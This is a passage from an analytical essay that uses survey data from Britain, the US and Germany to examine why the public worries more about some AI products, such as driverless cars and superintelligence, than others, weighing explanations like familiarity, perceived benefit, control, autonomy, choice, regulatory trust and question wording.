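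Police facial recognition was one of the most popular uses in the British survey, even though people can't refuse it, can't control it and often can't tell when it is operating. That fits poorly with the idea that these features make people dread a technology.

### Familiarity

If unfamiliarity causes alarm, experience with a technology should reduce that alarm. Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues examined this in *Adopting AI* (2023) with two surveys of 1,000 American adults each, in 2018 and 2020. Respondents rated their support for four autonomous technologies from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive).

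| Technology | Average support, 2018 | Average support, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 |
| Surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 |
| Vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 |
| Weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 |

The middle of the scale is 2.5, so by 2020 the average respondent leaned slightly against all four. The small rise for vehicles could be due to chance.

For the 2020 survey, the researchers built a familiarity score from people's use of AI at home and work, their use of automatic music and film recommendations, and a short quiz on machine learning. High scorers were more supportive than low scorers of autonomous vehicles (by 9%), surgery (10%) and cyber defence (6%), but not of weapons. Using AI accounted for nearly all of this difference. Quiz results made no significant difference to support for vehicles, surgery or cyber defence, but people who did well on the quiz were less supportive of autonomous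 weapons.

Experience with ride-hailing mattered more. Among the 564 people who had never used a ride-hailing app before the pandemic, 42% supported autonomous vehicles, compared with over 60% in every group that had. Horowitz and colleagues think this is because ride-hailing customers are already used to letting somebody else drive. The difference remained after they controlled for age, education and living in a city. However, people who try new apps may simply like new technology.

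According to the paper's full title, familiarity breeds "both trust and contempt". The proposed explanation for the contempt is that people who do a task themselves don't want a machine to take it over, but the evidence for this is thin. The 123 respondents without a driving licence rated autonomous vehicles 2.52 on average and licence holders rated them 2.37, a difference that could be due to chance. Autonomous surgery was also no more popular than autonomous vehicles, although this explanation implies it should have been, because nearly everyone already leaves surgery to somebody else.

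Familiarity also poorly explains the differences between products. Driverless cars were the best-known use of AI in the British survey and still caused the most concern. Chatbots have become far more familiar since 2024, but American voters' opinion of them has worsened. Superintelligence does fit the explanation, since nobody has experience of it and most people oppose it.

"Familiarity" can mean using a technology or knowing about it, and the two seem to have different effects. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, daily users of AI tools were more willing than others to see superhuman AI built, but the people who knew most about what AI can already do were the most opposed. Lundgren and Tallberg likewise found more support for regulation among people who knew more about AI. Companies may therefore fail to win people over by teaching them how their models work.

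### Perceived benefit

People may also tolerate a risk because they want the benefit that comes with it. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a survey of 1,100 Germans on 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as driving cars, making medical diagnoses or deciding about people's deaths. Each person rated a random 15 statements, so each statement received about 230 ratings. The ratings included how risky and how useful each possibility was, and how positive or negative people felt about it overall.

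With every rating on a scale from −100 to +100, the averages for the statements fit a simple formula closely:

overall feeling ≈ 0.67 × benefit − 0.49 × risk

Perceived benefit counted for more than perceived risk. A rise of about 15 points in perceived benefit is enough to offset a 20-point rise in perceived risk (0.49 × 20 / 0.67 = 14.6). The model behind this calculation accounts for over 96% of the differences between statements, but that figure overstates its explanatory power. People who dislike an idea tend to call it both dangerous and useless, so the three ratings may partly express the same feeling.

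Whether people expected a development had almost nothing to do with whether they liked it. German respondents expected self-driving cars more than any other development, including criminals misusing AI. Telling people that self-driving cars are inevitable is therefore unlikely to make the cars popular.

Perceived benefit explains people's views of facial recognition, which dread could not. In Britain, twice as many people saw a benefit in it as in driverless cars. Most adults can already drive, and few people believe that robotaxis would improve safety, which is the main benefit they offer society. An earlier study, *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020), found that people felt only slightly threatened by AI in medical treatment but more threatened by AI in hiring and lending. This is probably because a better diagnosis helps the patient, whereas faster screening of job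 applications mainly helps the employer.

However, the benefits people see in a product are a better guide to their overall opinion of it than to how much it concerns them. Fewer British respondents saw a benefit in mental health chatbots than in driverless cars, but more were concerned about the cars. Perceived benefits are also a poor guide to opinion on very capable AI. Most respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, but more than half still did not want it developed before it was shown to be safe.

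### Control

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 81% of Americans said they would want to rely on both an AI tool and a human to read medical scans if the AI were proven more accurate than a human. Another 14% would want to rely on the human alone and 3% on the AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, took this as a sign of how little people trust AI.

That is only partly right, because two readers can be better than one even if one is less accurate. Suppose 1,000 scans show a tumour, the AI misses 5% of them and the doctor misses 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.05 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 5 tumours, compared with 50 for the AI alone. In practice the gain would be smaller, since some tumours are hard for anyone to see, and a doctor may wrongly overrule the AI. There would also be more false alarms. But wanting both is sensible, and involving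 a doctor gives the patient someone to question or sue. The 14% who would rely only on the less accurate human are clearer evidence of distrust.

Other answers in the same poll suggest that people object more to AI making decisions than to AI supplying information. By 51% to 36%, Americans opposed the military using AI to select targets, but they were evenly divided on using it for surveillance. Four in five would refuse a job in which an AI program supervised them directly and assigned their tasks.

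The desire for control explains why drivers want automatic braking but not a driverless car. It also fits opinion on superintelligence, since the most popular demand in those polls was that companies first show they can control it. But most Americans feel safe as passengers when a human is driving, even though passengers control almost nothing. People seem to want a responsible human in charge and to care less about who it is.

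Users' control over a product doesn't explain opinions of chatbots well. Most parents don't want their teenagers using one for emotional support, even though a user can end the conversation at any moment. Parents may fear that a lonely teenager won't want to end it, but that is a concern about dependence rather than control.

### Autonomy and generality

If generality is what alarms people about AI, it is hard to explain why driverless cars worried the British much more than large language models did. Language models can do a wider range of tasks, such as writing letters and explaining tax forms. Even if alarm rises steeply once AI surpasses humans at everything, that wouldn't explain the greater worry about driverless cars.

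Autonomy, meaning that a system acts by itself, may explain the difference better. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,702 people in total. Participants read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Describing it as autonomous increased how threatening people found AI more than describing it as sentient did.

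Robotaxis and superintelligence act on their own, while an ordinary chatbot responds only when prompted. When software reads a cancer scan, a doctor still makes the decision. Public concern therefore matches how autonomous a product is more closely than how general it is. If autonomy is the right explanation, concern about chatbots should grow as companies turn them into agents that browse, spend money and send messages without asking first.

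Autonomy doesn't explain every case. Londoners are fairly relaxed about self-driving trains, and mental health chatbots worry people even though they aren't very autonomous. Pauketat and colleagues also measured how threatened people felt by AI in general, not by particular products. Describing an AI as autonomous made people feel more threatened but had no effect on which policies they supported, so autonomy may explain why people fear a technology but not why they want it banned.

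### Choice

People who dislike chatbots can avoid using them, but they cannot avoid sharing the road with self-driving cars, and a superintelligence would affect people who never agreed to it. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from things they choose, such as skiing, as from things imposed on them that bring similar benefits. Later researchers questioned the figure, partly because the risks people choose also tend to be familiar and easier to control.

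Adults tolerate chatbots for themselves but want protection for children partly because children are less able to judge what they are choosing. People may also have no choice about whether superintelligence affects them, which is a good reason to treat it differently from a consumer product.

But this explanation doesn't fit the polling on cars. If people mainly objected to risks they hadn't chosen, they would worry less about riding in a driverless car, which is optional, than about walking near one, which often isn't. In YouGov's May poll, however, the loss of confidence was larger for riding. Horowitz and colleagues similarly found in 2020 that people supported autonomous vehicles and surgery more than they were willing to use them personally. Average support for autonomous vehicles was 2.41, while willingness to ride in one was 2.19. The gap was wider for surgery, at 2.37 and 2.08. Facial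 recognition is another counterexample, since people can't opt out of police cameras.

### Trust in a regulator

People might also worry less about a product if they think a competent authority is watching it. This explanation fits medical AI, which doctors and health regulators supervise, and superintelligence, which has no regulator of its own. It doesn't fit driverless cars, which worry people more than almost any other AI product even though regulators have overseen vehicle safety for decades. Some people may not know what these regulators do, or may know that American ones don't approve new car models before sale.

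Several studies have tested whether people who trust the government want more regulation of AI or less. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey of Americans. The figures below show the change in support, in standard deviations, when one attitude rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.

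| Attitude | Support for slowing AI | Support for banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing AI as risky | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI itself | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk was the strongest influence. Age, income, politics and other background factors explained only 6 to 8% of the differences in support. Adding trust raised this to between 20 and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%. But some of that last increase is close to circular, because one question used to measure perceived risk was whether AI is likely to cause human extinction, and people who think it is will naturally want to ban AI that is smarter than humans.

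People who trusted the government were more likely to support slowing AI down, but only when compared with people who had the same level of trust in AI companies and the technology. Without that adjustment, they were no more supportive than others. They also tended to trust AI companies, and people who trust the companies see less need for restrictions. For example, if Ruth and her neighbour both distrust OpenAI and its technology, but only Ruth trusts the government, she is more likely to support a slowdown.

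Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between support for regulation and either trust in government or political ideology in their seven countries. Their results may differ from those of Bullock and colleagues because the studies asked people to support different things. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI "requires regulation", which even people who distrust officials can accept, while Bullock and colleagues asked about slowdowns and bans. Both studies found that people who see AI as risky want more regulation, which is the most reliable result in this research.

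Confidence in the rules doesn't seem to make people want fewer of them. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) uses a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. It found that 90% wanted legal requirements for AI, including 93% of those who thought the EU's plans were not strict enough and 92% of those who thought them appropriate. Support was clearly lower only among people who found the plans too strict, at 73%.

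Of the people who called the EU's planned AI rules appropriate, 29% strongly feared that AI would become uncontrollable, compared with 60% of those who wanted stricter rules. This could mean that good rules reassure people, or that frightened people consider any rules too weak. Cremaschi and colleagues cannot tell which, because everyone answered both questions in the same interview. Only 23% of respondents had heard of the rules before the survey, but 92% gave an opinion on them, so at least 69% judged rules that were new to them.

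### Wording

Some of the apparent differences between products arise because pollsters ask different questions about each one. They usually ask whether people would ride in a driverless car, what they use a chatbot for, and whether companies should build superintelligence before anyone has shown it to be safe. The first question brings out personal fear, the second is about habits, and the third makes caution the easy answer. If pollsters instead asked "Would you use a superintelligent doctor?" and "Should companies have to prove that robotaxis are safe before selling rides?", the public might seem relaxed about superintelligence and strict about cars.

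Small additions to a question can also change the result. With data centres, whether most voters wanted a ban depended on the alternative they were offered. In the 2020 survey by Horowitz and colleagues, average support for autonomous weapons rose from 2.03 to 2.31 when the question specified a mission of high importance to national security. In the German survey, the statement about AI as a "conversation partner in elderly care" was the second most popular of 71, whereas most British respondents worried that robots doing physical care work would lead to a loss of human contact. The two technologies differ, but "conversation partner" also suggests company in addition to existing care, while a care robot suggests a replacement for a nurse.

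Wording probably explains much of the variation in polls on superintelligence. It can't explain the British results, because every respondent had the same answer options for all eight uses and concern still varied widely. It also can't explain why American parents accept a chatbot for homework but reject the same one for emotional support.

### Wanting one product approved and another stopped

Commentators who welcome robotaxis but want superintelligence stopped can reach both conclusions from one rule. They might, for example, want to allow a technology when the evidence shows that it probably does more good than harm and when mistakes can be corrected. Waymo's crash record is good, and a city can take robotaxis off the road within a day if that record worsens. Superintelligence has no safety record, and some possible mistakes would be permanent.

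To take invented numbers, suppose that approving robotaxis a year early has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 10% chance of causing 1,000 deaths. The expected gain is 900 − 100 = 800 lives, so early approval is worth it. Now suppose that building superintelligence a year early would save 10 million lives through new medicines but add a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected loss is 80 million lives, eight times the gain.

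The second conclusion depends heavily on the added risk being 1%. At 0.1%, the expected loss would be 8 million lives, and going ahead would be slightly better than waiting. The two options are equal at about 0.125%. Two people with the same values could therefore disagree about a halt because one puts the danger at 1% and the other at 0.01%. Someone who also counts the generations that would never be born would want a halt at a much lower risk.

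Supporting one product while opposing another is inconsistent when the reason for opposing one applies equally to the other. Someone who rejects superintelligence because "machines should never make life-and-death decisions" can't consistently welcome robotaxis, which make such decisions whenever they brake for a pedestrian. It is also inconsistent to demand proof of perfect safety for one product but accept a good average for the other, unless one can point to a relevant difference, such as how bad the worst outcome could be.

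Supporting one product while opposing another can also be impractical when the first depends on the second. A robotaxi doesn't need a superintelligence, but an AI doctor that can handle any illness might need a general model much more capable than today's. Someone who wants that doctor approved next year and also wants to halt work on more capable models may not be able to have both. They would have to show that a specialised system could do the job.

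Few members of the public hold the combination in its pure form anyway, since most Americans want more regulation of driverless cars.

### The missing study

None of these surveys asked one random sample identical questions about self-driving cars, chatbots and superintelligence. We therefore cannot tell how much of the differences in opinion comes from the products themselves and how much from the pollsters' choice of questions and respondents.

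The German survey came closest, with 71 statements that included AI that drives cars, AI as a conversation partner and AI that sees humans as a threat. But each person rated only 15 statements, so only about 0.8% of the 1,100 respondents, or around nine people, would be expected to have rated all three ((15 × 14 × 13) / (71 × 70 × 69)). The sample also came from an online research pool, and the ratings did not cover what the law should allow.

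A better study would present the products in random order, with a neutral description of each that is a few sentences long and similar in length to the others. It would then ask how worried people are about each product, what benefit they expect, whether the government should allow, restrict or stop it, and whether anyone is ready to manage it. Respondents could also rate each product on Slovic's characteristics, which would show whether dread, control or choice best predicts their answers.

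Adding a fourth product would help to separate autonomy from generality:

| | A human makes the decisions | The system acts by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Driver assistance | Robotaxi |
| General | Chatbot that answers questions | AI agent that carries out tasks |

The chatbot and the agent should cause the most concern if people are alarmed by generality, and the robotaxi and the agent if they are alarmed by autonomy.
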